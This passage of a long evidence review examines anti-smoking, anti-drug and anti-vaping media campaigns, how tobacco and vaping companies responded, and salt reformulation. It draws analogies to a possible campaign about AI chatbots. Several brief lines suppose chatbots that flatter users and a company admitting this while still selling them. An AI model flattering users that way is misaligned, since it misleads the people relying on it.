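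This result conflicts with the 2009 finding, which also covered people aged about 20. But Farrelly and colleagues counted all truth advertising since 2000, while Colston and colleagues counted one year of it and mixed it with state campaigns. The Colston data also run well into the period when teenagers were moving from television to the internet, which GRPs do not capture. Colston and colleagues suggest that campaigns probably work in the short term and that the effect fades. If so, truth may have only delayed some teenagers' first cigarettes until after they left school.

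### An experiment in seven communities

These studies all rely on advertising that was not distributed at random, but one project came closer to a true experiment. Between 2000 and 2002, researchers surveyed about 35,000 students at 83 schools in seven communities across five states. All but one of the communities had received relatively little truth advertising. The researchers matched the communities, randomly chose which would receive more, and raised the advertising in two of them to 100–120% of the national average.

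Davis and colleagues report that extra advertising for the truth campaign made no significant difference to smoking or related attitudes in the communities that received it. Gross rating points, a measure of how much advertising is delivered, rose sharply there, but students were only slightly more aware of truth than students elsewhere.

This is the best-designed test of the truth campaign, and it deserves more attention than campaigners give it. It is strong evidence against a large effect, which should have produced a visible change when places that had been getting much less advertising were raised to ordinary national levels. It is weaker evidence against a small effect, because with two communities on one side of the comparison and five on the other, ordinary differences between towns could easily hide a drop of 1.6 points. The difference in exposure was also smaller than the researchers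 intended. Across all seven communities, 85% of students had medium or high recall of the campaign, so many students in the communities without extra advertising had apparently seen it anyway.

After the experiment found no difference, Davis and colleagues compared individual students by how often they remembered seeing truth ads. Among students who did not smoke at the start, those who recalled the ads often had 25% lower odds of becoming smokers than those who rarely or never did. Students who recalled them only sometimes were not significantly less likely to take up smoking. Those who recalled them often were also more likely to think that cigarette companies try to get young people to start.

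These figures are close to the 2009 estimate, but they cannot replace the failed experiment because students who remember an anti-smoking campaign may differ in many ways from classmates who don't. The researchers adjusted for several such differences, including friends who smoke, hours of television, willingness to take risks and whether students already knew of the campaign at the start. But they had no initial measure of how often students had seen it. Only 47% of the students completed all three surveys, and smokers were among the most likely to drop out. The researchers tried to correct for this by giving more weight to remaining students who resembled those who had left.

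The same caution applies to the study's most quoted finding, about "Think. Don't Smoke," a campaign Philip Morris ran from 1998 to 2002. Its advertisements showed model teenagers explaining why they chose not to smoke. Among students who had no plans to smoke, those who often recalled the campaign had 76% higher odds of later saying they would smoke soon.

Critics have taken this as evidence that the company's campaign backfired, or that Philip Morris designed it to fail. But recall of the campaign was not associated with the study's other four measures of intention or with actually starting to smoke. Among students at low risk of smoking, it was associated with somewhat stronger anti-smoking beliefs. A comparison of television ratings from 1999 to 2002 with surveys of more than 100,000 students also found little relation between tobacco companies' youth advertising and smoking. Overall,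 the evidence suggests that "Think. Don't Smoke" did no measurable good. Lessons in using chatbots wisely might be similarly ineffective if an AI company paid for them.

### What happened when Florida stopped

Florida is a different kind of test, because the state cut its truth programme to almost nothing. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* covers eight telephone surveys, each of about 1,800 people aged 12 to 17. Smoking fell by 31.3% between the campaign's start in 1998 and its end in 2001. If the advertising caused the fall, smoking should have stopped falling or risen afterwards.

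Smoking fell by another 14.6% between 2001 and 2004, and 64% of teenagers could still describe the advertising years after it had gone off the air. Then, between 2004 and 2006, smoking rose by 21.2% among those aged 16 or over. The explanation in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* is that teenagers who had grown up with the campaign stayed influenced by it until they became too old for the survey, and the younger ones who replaced them had hardly seen it.

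This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The study had no comparison state, and the national truth campaign was still running. The rise among older teenagers was significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for change only in the predicted direction. On the usual two-tailed test, chance would produce a difference that large about 11% of the time. The 6.8% rise among all teenagers was not significant even on the one-tailed test. Florida's experience is still a reason to doubt that one burst of advertising has a lasting effect, since children who never saw the ads become teenagers each year.

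### A billion dollars without a result

Large budgets and professional advertising do not guarantee any effect. The US government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign between 1998 and 2004, according to *The Best Laid Plans*, a brief on the campaign's evaluation. That is about $160 million a year, more than the truth campaign spent at its peak. The anti-drug campaign aimed to teach 9- to 18-year-olds to refuse illegal drugs, keep them from starting, and persuade occasional users to stop.

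The US Government Accountability Office, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *No Significant Effects from Exposure to Federal Antidrug Media Campaign*, reported that exposure to the federal antidrug media campaign had no significant effect on whether young people started or quit using marijuana. In some groups, including girls and those aged 12½ to 13, teenagers who had seen more of the campaign were more likely to start.

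The official evaluators, Robert Hornik and colleagues, suggested in a 2006 report that the campaign's poor results may have come from advertisements that made teenagers think other young people were using marijuana. The report is quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluation Shows Poor Results for ONDCP Youth Antidrug Media Campaign*. A warning that millions of teenagers confide in chatbots could likewise make teenagers think their peers are using AI companions.

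The anti-drug campaign's failure also makes the truth campaign's results more credible in one respect. If teenagers who dislike drugs are more likely to remember anti-drug advertising, studies based on memory should make any campaign look effective. The evaluation of the anti-drug campaign still found poor results, so researchers do not always find that a campaign worked.

### Does blaming the industry matter?

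Unlike the anti-drug campaign, truth had an industry to blame. If this explains the difference in their results, it would support the AI proposal. Reviewers collected 60 studies of industry denormalisation published up to the end of 2010. They concluded that it reduces smoking, keeps young people from starting and makes smokers more inclined to quit, with mixed evidence on some other outcomes. They did not pool the studies into a single estimate, so their review indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

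It also doesn't show whether other messages would have worked as well. England's anti-smoking advertisements covered health damage and ways to quit, and did not attack the industry. Sims and colleagues studied them using surveys of more than 80,000 adults between 2002 and 2010, and found that 400 extra GRPs in a month were associated with 3% lower odds of smoking two months later. Smoking fell by 3.7 percentage points between 2002 and 2009, and they estimated that the advertisements accounted for 0.5 points, or 13.5% of the decline. It is unsurprising that this share is smaller than truth's 22%, because the surveys covered adults, many of them already addicted.

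The Real Cost, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) youth campaign, also concentrates on harm to health. *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths* estimated that exposure to the campaign kept 348,398 people aged 11 to 18 from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. That is in the same range as the estimates for the truth campaign. The estimates come from different years and methods, so they can't be used to rank the campaigns, but they provide no evidence that attacking the industry works better than describing the harm. The main reason for an AI campaign to attack companies would therefore have to be the effect on legislators or on the companies themselves.

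### The fall in youth vaping

Vaping is a more recent case, and its rates changed much faster. In 2017, 8.1% of American middle and high school students had vaped in the past 30 days. The figure rose to 20.0% in 2019, then fell to 13.3% within a year and to 5.9% in 2024, the latest national rate given by Wang, Gamst and colleagues (2026) in *EVALI, anti-vaping advertising, quit attempts, and susceptibility*.

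The FDA and Truth Initiative both launched national anti-vaping campaigns in 2018. Several states had their own by 2019, including California, whose campaign accused the tobacco industry of using flavours to hook children. From July 2019, newspapers also covered an outbreak of severe lung injuries among people who vaped, which put more than 2,800 in hospital and killed 68.

Wang and colleagues used surveys of more than 260,000 California students to compare the influence of the advertising with that of news about the injuries. One survey took place before the national campaigns, and the other ran from September 2019 to March 2020. The last two columns below give odds ratios from the later survey, adjusted for the students' background and habits. A value of 1 means that students who had seen the advertising or heard of the injuries had the same odds as those who had not.

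| Outcome | 2017–18 | 2019–20 | Saw anti-vaping advertising | Heard of the lung injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vapers who had tried to quit in the past year | 28.8% | 53.2% | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Vapers who intended to quit | 56.9% | 79.1% | 1.40 | 1.75 |
| Students who had never vaped but were open to it | 30.3% | 25.7% | 1.02 (no significant difference) | 0.74 |

Students who had seen anti-vaping advertising were only slightly more likely to try to quit. Among students who had never vaped, the advertising made no difference to whether they would accept a vape from a friend. News of the injuries was more strongly associated with all three outcomes. Wang and colleagues call this remarkable because the two national campaigns together cost more than $100 million a year, while the news coverage was free.

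The odds ratios rely on what students remembered, so they do not prove that either influence caused the change. The question about lung injuries asked only whether students had heard of people getting sick or dying from vapes, and some may have been thinking of general warnings. But the gap between the two surveys is hard to dismiss, because the share of vapers who tried to quit nearly doubled in two years and that rate usually changes slowly.

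The news coverage had a drawback too. The main cause of the injuries was vitamin E acetate in illegal cannabis vapes, but most of the California teenagers who had heard of the outbreak wrongly blamed nicotine. Some of the fall in vaping may therefore have come from a misunderstanding, which is close to what Andrew Ng fears from campaigns about AI. Like Adam Raine's death, the outbreak drew attention that no campaign had paid for, and although campaigns can prepare for such events, they can't control when they happen.

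### Trials of anti-vaping messages

Randomised trials don't rely on people remembering which messages they saw, because chance decides who sees them. *Effectiveness of vaping prevention campaign messages on cognitive and behaviorally proximal outcomes* (Akca Sumengen, Adekeye and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 American trials with 11,235 participants aged 11 to 29. In the six trials whose results on perceived risk could be pooled, people who saw the messages rated vaping as riskier than people who did not, by a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers call this a moderate effect, although it is nearer to small on the scale they use.

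Behaviour was harder to change. In three trials, the messages reduced openness to vaping by 0.166 standard deviations. This means the average person who saw them was less open to vaping than about 57% of those who had not, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect. In the two trials that measured firm intentions to vape, the pooled effect was not statistically significant.

Few of the trials measured vaping itself. In one that did, Noar and colleagues showed 1,514 teenagers either advertisements from The Real Cost or plain videos about vaping, three a week for three weeks. Those who saw the advertisements reported vaping on slightly fewer days in the past week. But these teenagers had agreed to watch. When other researchers put warnings on petrol pumps and shop doors, only about 32% of the young people they surveyed noticed them, and the warnings changed neither attitudes nor intentions.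 The small effects in Akca Sumengen and colleagues' pooled figures are therefore likely to be even smaller in ordinary life, where people can ignore the campaigns.

Only one of the 13 trials closely resembles the truth approach. In *Effects of a Social Media Intervention on Vaping Intentions*, Evans, Bingenheimer and colleagues (2024) tested four 15-second Truth Initiative videos that accuse vaping companies of testing their products on the public. The researchers randomly assigned 1,491 Americans aged 18 to 24 to see the videos 0, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times in their Facebook and Instagram feeds between surveys.

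After 60 days, 854 people were still taking part. Those assigned to see more of the videos were no less likely to intend to vape and no angrier at vaping companies. They also did not report seeing significantly more of the videos, much as students in the community experiment had hardly noticed the extra truth advertising. Current vapers became a little less keen to continue and a little angrier at the companies, but this was an unplanned analysis of only 157 people, so the result could easily be due to chance.

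A larger trial should give a better answer. Evans, Ichimiya and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Baseline Evaluation of Social Media Vaping Prevention Trial*, recruited more than 8,300 young adults and will measure whether they vape about nine months later. They designed the trial to detect a modest change, expecting 90% of vapers who saw no videos to still be vaping at the end, compared with 85% of those in the group that saw the most. The paper describes the participants and method but does not yet report results. Most of the new videos are about vaping and mental health, so even a clear success would not show much about attacks on the industry.

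### Flavour bans as a rival explanation

Between late 2019 and mid-2020, while the campaigns were running, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Rhode Island banned the sale of flavoured e-cigarettes. If the bans contributed to the fall in teenage vaping, less of it can be attributed to the campaigns.

*State-Level Flavored E-Cigarette Bans and Initiation Rates Among Youths and Adults* (Lin, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2026) followed 72,170 people who had never vaped. It compared the change in the share who started vaping in four states that banned flavored e-cigarettes with the change in 36 states without a ban. This method, difference-in-differences, removes any trend that the two groups of states share. Among people aged 18 to 24, the bans reduced the share who started vaping by about six percentage points, though the true figure could be anywhere from one to eleven.

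The bans were not associated with a significant change in how many teenagers started vaping. The share of 12- to 17-year-olds who started between surveys fell from 8.9% to 6.3% in states with bans and from 9.5% to 6.4% in the other states. Lin and colleagues point out that shops already could not legally sell to teenagers, who often get vapes from friends or illegal sellers. Other studies of several states in 2024 and 2025 also found that the bans had little effect on teenage vaping.

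State flavour bans are therefore a poor explanation for the fall among school students, but advertising was not necessarily the cause. Several other changes affected the whole country within a few months. Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, the FDA restricted most flavoured cartridges in January 2020, and schools closed in March. Comparing states cannot separate the effects of these changes from one another, or from those of national advertising and the news about lung injuries. In England, youth vaping kept rising after a brief dip in 2021. This suggests that something particular to the United States mattered, but the campaigns were not the only difference between the two countries.

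### How large an effect is defensible

For smoking, the best available estimate is still the one from 2005. After two years of national advertising at more than $100 million a year, about 18% of students smoked, compared with an estimated 19.6% without the campaign, or roughly 8% fewer young smokers. It is safer to treat this as near the top of the plausible range, because city teenagers may account for part of the difference, people connected with the campaign helped to produce the estimate, and the community experiment is compatible with anything from no effect up to about that size. The English estimate, from researchers with no stake in the truth campaign, makes a small effect more likely than none.

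Laroia and Slaiman are right that the truth campaign helped to reduce teenage smoking, but the evaluations do not show that it caused most of the long decline since 2000. The estimate that it accounted for 22% of the decline covers only 1999 to 2002, when the campaign had the most funding. By 2009 its funding had dropped by more than half from the 2001 peak, and smoking was still declining.

The evidence doesn't support a comparable figure for vaping. The advertising probably encouraged some teenagers who already vaped to try to quit. Trials suggest that watching the ads can make other teenagers a little less curious about vaping, but the California survey found no sign of this effect outside trials.

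For a company, the effect on sales matters more than the percentage. If each teenage smoker brought in about $260 a year, 300,000 fewer of them would have cost the industry about $78 million a year. The loss would have grown as those teenagers became adults who did not smoke, but in the early years it would have been less than 1% of the industry's average annual marketing spending.

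## How tobacco and vaping companies responded

The national truth campaign probably reduced tobacco companies' sales only slightly in its early years, but one company still took it to court. The industry had already fought several state campaigns. The companies also changed their public statements, their marketing and eventually some of their products. In most cases, lawsuits, regulators and falling cigarette sales explain the timing of these changes better than the campaigns do.

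### Attacks on the campaigns

The National Cancer Institute describes four strategies that the tobacco industry used against anti-smoking campaigns: preventing them from starting, cutting off their money, weakening their message or narrowing their audience, and claiming that they duplicated the companies' own youth programmes. In the mid-1980s Minnesota became the first state to pay for a statewide anti-smoking media campaign, and the industry used most of these strategies there. Its lobbying arm, the Tobacco Institute, called the plan "a revolutionary attack on our industry" and promoted a rival youth programme, "Helping Youth Decide." The industry's spending on lobbying in the state more than tripled, to about $230,000 a year. The legislature cut the campaign's budget in 1990, and Governor Arne Carlson ended the campaign in 1993 because of a fiscal crisis, although the state was building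 up a reserve.

The industry's response is best documented in California, where voters raised the cigarette tax in 1988 and set aside a fifth of the new money for programmes to reduce smoking. Eight days after the state first broadcast "Industry Spokesman," the advertisement set in a tobacco company's boardroom, Kurt Malmgren of the Tobacco Institute told its president that a lawsuit had no realistic chance of success. He also advised against replying with advertisements, because the industry wanted the public to argue about the state's advertisements rather than about tobacco companies.

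Six weeks later Terry Eagan, a Philip Morris official, described a quieter plan. California expected a $3.6 billion budget shortfall, and the industry wanted hospitals, clinics, dentists and ambulance operators to ask for the campaign's money. Eagan wrote that "under no circumstances can we visibly participate." The campaign kept its money that year, but the number of new advertisements fell from 113 in 1990 to six in 1991.

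Pete Wilson, whom a Philip Morris lobbyist had called "pro-tobacco," became governor in 1991. His January 1992 budget suspended the campaign's funding, and his administration declined to sign a new advertising contract. The American Lung Association sued, and in April a judge ruled that Wilson could not divert the money to other purposes. The state went six to nine months without an advertising contract.

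Wilson's administration also restricted what the advertisements could say. It pulled "Nicotine Soundbites," which showed tobacco executives telling Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, after the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds threatened to sue. In 1996 it banned the expressions "tobacco industry," "profit," "nicotine addiction" and "lies" from the campaign. California produced one new advertisement that year.

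Smoking in California then fell more slowly. One estimate cited by the National Cancer Institute is that Californians smoked 840 million more packs between 1994 and 1998, worth about $1.2 billion, than they would have if the programme had stayed as effective as before. The estimate covers the whole programme, not only its advertisements. Still, sales on this scale gave the companies a strong reason to weaken the campaign. Weakening it also brought back customers without any change to the cigarette.

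The industry's memos show what it wanted but do not prove that Wilson acted at its request. The state was short of money, and he said that nobody had shown the campaign to be effective. A governor could cut a fund for AI awareness campaigns for either reason, as a favour to the industry or to balance a budget. Earmarking the money in law helps but does not guarantee it. Massachusetts voters had also dedicated a cigarette tax to tobacco control, and when the governor cut the programme in 2002, campaigners sued and lost. The programme's budget fell from $48 million to $3.2 million by 2005.

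### Lorillard's case against truth

The companies had tried to limit the national truth campaign in advance, through the settlement's ban on "vilification" and personal attacks. In January 2002 Lorillard gave notice that it would sue the campaign's foundation for breaking that ban. The foundation sued first, asking a Delaware court to declare its advertisements lawful. Lorillard initially wanted $1 in damages, but in 2003 it demanded the return of everything it had paid the foundation since 1999. If it had won, other companies could have made the same demand and bankrupted the foundation.

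Lorillard focused on four advertisements. In "Shredder," young people with a wood chipper stood outside Philip Morris's headquarters and offered to destroy the company's embarrassing reports. In the radio advertisement "Dog Walker," a caller offered to sell Lorillard dog urine because it contains urea, a chemical the company put in its cigarettes.

The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in July 2006. The settlement did not define vilification, so the judges used dictionaries and concluded that it meant a denunciation that was "both unfounded and abusive or slanderous." They agreed with Lorillard that the advertisements targeted tobacco companies, but the young people in them were usually friendly, and Lorillard did not dispute the facts they mentioned. The lower court had found one breach, a web page that let visitors send form emails, some of them abusive, to tobacco employees.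 It awarded nothing because the foundation had removed the feature and Lorillard had blocked the emails for less than $1,000.

The ruling lets a campaign use accurate facts to embarrass a company. But the judges also held that tobacco companies could sue the foundation over the settlement's terms, and the foundation spent more than four years defending itself. An AI company that negotiated a similar clause could put a campaign through the same expense, even if the company lost.

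The case did not change cigarettes themselves. In 2004 Lorillard's lawyers said the company did not object to the claim that cigarettes contained urea, only to the implication that it would use dog urine. It was not up to the judges to decide whether cigarettes should contain urea.

### Philip Morris changes its image

In 1999 Philip Morris, the industry leader, launched a public relations programme it called PM21 internally. *Soda and Tobacco Industry Corporate Social Responsibility Campaigns* (Dorfman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2012) quotes a confidential document that gave the programme's purpose as changing "the public's perception of Philip Morris." Advertisements and a website publicised the company's donations to the arts and to work on homelessness and domestic abuse. PM21 improved the company's standing among the few people who had no opinion of it, but hardened the views of the large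 majority who already disliked it.

Philip Morris had several reasons to act in 1999. Whistleblowers and lawsuits had exposed its internal documents, it had just signed the settlement with the states, and the federal government was suing the industry under racketeering law. Campaigns also hurt its reputation, but the company would probably have wanted to improve it even without them.

Campaigners had a clearer effect on the companies' own youth programmes. Philip Morris gave schoolchildren book covers printed with its name, and Lorillard used the slogan "Tobacco Is Whacko If You're a Teen." Teachers, officials and students complained that such programmes made smoking more attractive. Dorfman and colleagues say campaigners who exposed the industry's conduct helped pressure the companies into dropping them. In this case, public pressure changed the companies' behaviour only by ending a form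 of public relations.

In *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Fooks, Gilmore and colleagues (2012) offer an explanation for why criticism didn't lead to deeper changes. They studied documents from British American Tobacco, including a report on interviews with 12 senior staff in December 1996. The staff knew that the company was losing political influence, but they blamed this on poor communication and complained that other harmful industries got fairer treatment. The company later used its social responsibility work to divide the groups that wanted regulation.

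This evidence is limited because the company commissioned the interviews to improve its communications strategy, so managers were likely to talk about communication. Not every tobacco executive saw the problem as one of communication. In the early 1990s, Philip Morris's senior managers seriously considered leaving the tobacco business, partly because campaigners had made smoking less acceptable, but the company stayed in it.

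### Why Philip Morris admitted that smoking is addictive

The industry had believed since the 1960s that nicotine was addictive, but denied it in public for decades. According to an internal Tobacco Institute memo, a company "can't defend smoking as 'free choice'" if the smoker is addicted. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* (Elias, Hendlin and Ling, 2018) uses 153 Philip Morris documents to trace how the company gave up its denial. In October 1997, the company told a Senate committee that smoking was addictive "under some definitions." In 1999, weeks after the federal racketeering suit began, it acknowledged on its website overwhelming evidence that smoking was addictive in the ordinary sense. In 2000, after further criticism, it said it agreed with that evidence.

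Philip Morris expected its new website to help it in court in two ways. Smokers would find it harder to win damages if the company had warned them. The racketeering case also depended on showing that the companies were likely to commit fraud in future, and Philip Morris argued that the website made such fraud impossible. In 2006 a federal court barred the companies from ever again denying that nicotine was addictive.

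The truth campaign cannot have caused the first concession, because Florida did not broadcast the campaign's first advertisements until April 1998. California's campaign had been running for years by then, and Elias and colleagues include poor approval ratings among the pressures on the company. Still, legal risk explains the timing and wording of the concessions much better than the campaigns do.

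The admission also did not make cigarettes any less addictive. In 2000 Philip Morris had a group of its own pharmacologists and psychologists study why people smoke, partly to inform possible changes to the product. They concluded that nicotine was "not the sole determinant" and that friends, stress and income also mattered. In public, the company continued to emphasize nicotine. An AI company could similarly admit that its chatbot flatters users, gain some legal protection by having warned them, and keep selling the same chatbot.

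### Marketing limits came from governments

Federal regulators unintentionally tested anti-smoking advertising on a large scale in the late 1960s. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that television and radio stations carrying cigarette commercials must also give free airtime to anti-smoking messages. Stations typically broadcast one such message for every three cigarette commercials. The National Cancer Institute cites an estimate that the messages reduced smoking by 531 cigarettes per person a year, while cigarette advertising raised it by 95.

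Congress then banned cigarette commercials on television and radio from January 1971. The ban changed cigarette marketing, but it also ended the most effective anti-smoking campaign of the time, because stations no longer had to carry its messages. Tobacco companies put more money into billboards, magazines and sports sponsorship, and smoking began to rise again.

The 1998 settlement prohibited the participating tobacco companies from aiming their marketing at people under 18, using cartoon characters, or advertising on billboards and public transport. The companies agreed to these limits to end the states' lawsuits. The national truth campaign could not have brought the limits about, because the same settlement created and funded the campaign.

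When advertising was restricted, tobacco companies could still market cigarettes in other ways. The advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids argues that the companies ran youth smoking prevention campaigns to head off stronger policies while increasing their spending on marketing. Similarly, a law that banned companies from advertising chatbots to children would not stop a company from making the free version of its chatbot more attractive to them.

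### Juul's flavours

Juul Labs, the leading US vaping company, withdrew several flavours under pressure from regulators, a change that could be mistaken for a campaign victory. In September 2018 the FDA called teenage vaping an epidemic and gave Juul and four other brands 60 days to explain how they would prevent it. In November Juul stopped selling its mango, fruit, creme and cucumber pods in shops, two days before the FDA announced plans to restrict such sales. It ended online sales of those flavours in October 2019, after the federal government said it would remove most flavoured vapes from the market. It withdrew mint the following month.

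Each withdrawal followed a specific threat from regulators. The national anti-vaping campaigns were running by then, and public anger no doubt made it easier for the FDA to act. In 2019 Juul also faced lawsuits and the lung injury outbreak. Nobody can isolate the effect of the advertising, and the threat of regulation alone would have given Juul enough reason to act.

Juul's public relations resembled the tobacco companies'. In 2018 it promised $30 million over three years to prevent underage vaping. *New image, same tactics* (Watts, Rose and colleagues, 2024) cites a review which found that Juul spent more on publicising its good works than on the prevention work itself. It concentrated this publicity in places where officials were investigating its marketing, and its prevention campaign was poorly designed to reach parents.

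In January 2020 the FDA announced that it would prioritise action against pods and cartridges in flavours other than tobacco and menthol. Disposable vapes, which the policy did not prioritise, then became very popular, and some companies sold flavour enhancers for unflavoured pods. Juul's flavours disappeared, but teenagers could easily buy sweet vapes from other companies. Similarly, when New Zealand required disposable vapes to have removable batteries, shops soon sold compliant models for NZ$5.

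A campaign or rule that focuses on one well-known chatbot could likewise send users to a less careful competitor. To make users safer, it would have to cover the products they would switch to.

### "Smoke-free" products and falling cigarette sales

Philip Morris International, which separated from its American parent in 2008 and sells Marlboro outside the United States, made the industry's most substantial change to its products. It developed IQOS, a device that heats tobacco instead of burning it, and promised customers a "smoke-free" future, a disputed term. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives* (Fitzpatrick, Bertscher and Gilmore, 2022) describes the company's smoke-free products as a small part of its business in 2019, but by 2024 they brought in more than a third of its revenue.

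The company had strong commercial reasons for this. Cigarette sales were falling, particularly in richer countries, as governments banned advertising and introduced plain packaging. The company also had official encouragement to develop less harmful products, since the US Institute of Medicine had conditionally endorsed tobacco harm reduction in 2001. The original Philip Morris soon told investors that such products were central to its ability to "accelerate growth."

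Industry denormalisation gave the company one reason to develop IQOS, alongside falling sales and the chance to sell existing smokers a profitable replacement. A leaked plan for 2014 to 2024 described the company's worry about its "demonization" and made "normalization" a priority. The new products also helped it present itself as a partner of health officials, who were supposed to keep the industry out of policymaking under an international tobacco treaty.

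Fitzpatrick and colleagues argue that the company's public message was misleading. They found that from 2012 to 2019 it emphasised change in its videos and web pages, but emphasised the strength of its cigarette brands to shareholders. Part of this contrast comes from the type of document, since annual reports are mostly about sales in any industry. The sample of videos was also small, at fewer than 4,500 words. The company's continued promotion of cigarettes is better evidence that it had not abandoned them.

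None of these companies reformulated a product because of an awareness campaign alone. Advertising helped to embarrass them and may have made political action easier, but the companies that changed what they sold also faced regulators or had a new product that could make money. Without regulatory pressure or a potentially profitable new product, an AI company would be more likely to respond to a campaign with a new slogan or a parental guide than with a model that flatters users less.

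### Do anti-industry campaigns build support for regulation?

Campaigns could still influence products indirectly, by making voters more willing to regulate companies. Several surveys are consistent with this. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2019) surveyed 13,964 secondary school students in Hong Kong for *Adolescent Support for Tobacco Control Policies and Associations with Tobacco Denormalization Beliefs*. Among non-smokers, those who thought worse of the tobacco industry were more likely to support each of 14 proposed policies, such as higher taxes and stronger warnings. Among the 718 smokers, the connection was clear for only two or three policies.

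In *Association between tobacco industry denormalisation beliefs and support for tobacco endgame policies*, Yao, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among 2,810 Hong Kong adults. They asked about seven criticisms of the industry, including that it hides harm and spreads false information. People were about 6% more likely to support a total ban on tobacco sales for each additional criticism they accepted.

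Neither survey shows that a campaign caused these opinions. Hong Kong had not run a large anti-tobacco campaign for several years before the student survey, so the students had probably formed their views in other ways. People who already want strict laws may also be more willing to believe criticisms of the industry. One of the seven criticisms in the adult survey, that manufacturers should be responsible for health problems, is already close to an opinion about policy.

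There is less evidence about actual advertising. A 1998 evaluation of California's campaign found that young people who had seen more of it were more supportive of limits on tobacco marketing. A US study that Chen and colleagues describe compared television markets and found more support for indoor smoking bans where there had been more anti-industry advertising, but no such link for bans on tobacco advertising. Advertisements about the harms of smoking showed the same pattern. Indoor smoking bans directly restrict smokers rather than companies, so the study gives little support to the claim that matters most for AI, that advertising can build support for restricting companies.

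*Competing with big business* reports another disappointing result, from an experiment on alcohol and sugary drinks. In the trial, 6,000 people saw either a control message or one of four messages in favour of regulation, some of which also told a story or used prebunking. Only the message that combined standard arguments with a story clearly raised support for the policy, and only by a small amount, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. None of the four changed people's beliefs about the industry. A long advertising campaign might do more than a single message, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would.

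Public support also has to become law, and in tobacco control the law often came before the campaign. California's voters, for example, approved the tax before the state produced any advertisements. Florida's campaign was popular, and 57% of young people had heard of it within months, but legislators still cut its budget the following year. The evidence makes it plausible that anti-industry campaigns help regulators, but no study described here traces a campaign from its advertisements to a law and then to a safer product.

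Passing a law would not end company resistance either. *The policy implementation playbook* (2026), a review of how tobacco companies behave once new rules take effect, describes the evidence as fragmented across countries and types of policy. The popularity of disposable vapes after 2020 is one reason for an AI campaign to reserve some money to check whether companies comply.

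## When public information has led companies to make safer products

Tobacco campaigners mostly wanted people to stop buying cigarettes, whereas most chatbot users want to keep their chatbot and would benefit from a safer one. Food, cars and restaurants are closer comparisons because nobody wanted the public to give up bread or driving. Researchers have measured how much these products improved after governments or independent testers publicised their hazards.

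### Salt in British food

In 2003 the UK government set out to reduce adults' average salt intake to 6 g a day. It combined a public campaign about the health risks of salt with voluntary targets for manufacturers in each category of food. Salt intake could therefore fall because shoppers chose different food or because companies changed their recipes.

The economists Rachel Griffith, Martin O'Connell and Kate Smith found a way to separate these causes using the average saltiness of a shopping basket. Suppose a household buys equal weights of bread with 1.2 g of salt per 100 g and soup with 0.8 g, for an average of 1.0 g. If the baker cuts the bread to 1.0 g and the household buys the same amounts, the average falls to 0.9 g, entirely because of reformulation. If the household then buys more bread, raising it to 60% of the weight, the average rises to 0.92 g because of the household's choice.

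*Product reformulation effective in reducing dietary salt intake*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, describes a study of the purchases of 15,000 to 25,000 British households at a time. Between 2005 and 2011, the salt content of groceries fell by 5.1%. It would have fallen by 6.5% if shoppers had not moved slightly towards saltier products. Reformulation, mainly of bread, condiments, breakfast cereals, biscuits, pastry and pies, therefore accounted for all of the improvement.

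These figures leave out restaurant and takeaway meals. *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* (Gressier, Sassi and Frost, 2021) applied the same method to food diaries, which include them. It compared the diaries of 1,334 people in 2008/09 with those of 995 people in 2016/17. Sodium, the component of salt linked to high blood pressure, fell by 17%, from 94.8 to 78.7 mg per 100 g of food and drink. Reformulation accounted for 12.0 mg of the 16.1 mg fall, and changes in what people chose accounted for only 1.6 mg. Most of the rest came from salty products disappearing before the second survey.

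Reformulation cut sodium in solid food by 27.5 mg per 100 g, much more than people's choices changed it. Those choices raised sodium by 3.2 mg per 100 g with table salt included and lowered it by 9.3 mg without it, but the diaries recorded table salt unreliably.

The public campaign did reach people, and about two-thirds of the population knew the salt guideline by 2007, but it seems to have had little effect on their shopping. Sharma (2019) examined loyalty-card records from a large supermarket and found only limited evidence that the campaign had worked. It may have changed habits at home, since *Fewer adults add salt at the table* reports a drop in that habit after the campaign began. But Gressier and colleagues found no fall in the share of people who said they added salt while cooking. The Institute for Fiscal Studies also points out that people might have chosen even saltier food without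 the campaign.

Even if the campaign had little effect on what people bought, it may have led manufacturers to cooperate by convincing them that the public cared about salt, or that the government would legislate if they missed the targets. There is better evidence that the regulator mattered. The Food Standards Agency ran the programme until 2010 and persuaded companies to reduce salt slowly but steadily, according to an article by Graham MacGregor, Britain's leading advocate of eating less salt, that the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2015) describes. A new government then moved responsibility for nutrition to the Department of Health, which left it unclear who was in charge. Salt intake fell faster between 2004 and 2010 than it did from 2011, according to research that Gressier and colleagues cite. However, companies may have made the easiest recipe changes first, so the slowdown could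 have happened under the old regulator too.

Reformulation can also fail if customers seek out what the company removed. UMass Amherst describes a study of a US salt-reduction initiative in which consumers' choices offset the companies' changes. One of the researchers, Rojas, concluded that policy should focus more on how people eat. Similarly, if a company made its chatbot less flattering, users could switch to a more flattering one.

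### Crash-test ratings

American buyers have been able to compare cars' crash-test results since the late 1970s, when the federal government began its New Car Assessment Program. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, added its own tests in 1995 to encourage safer designs than the law required. In the first test, a car travelling at 40 miles per hour hits a barrier that overlaps 40% of its front. IIHS rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

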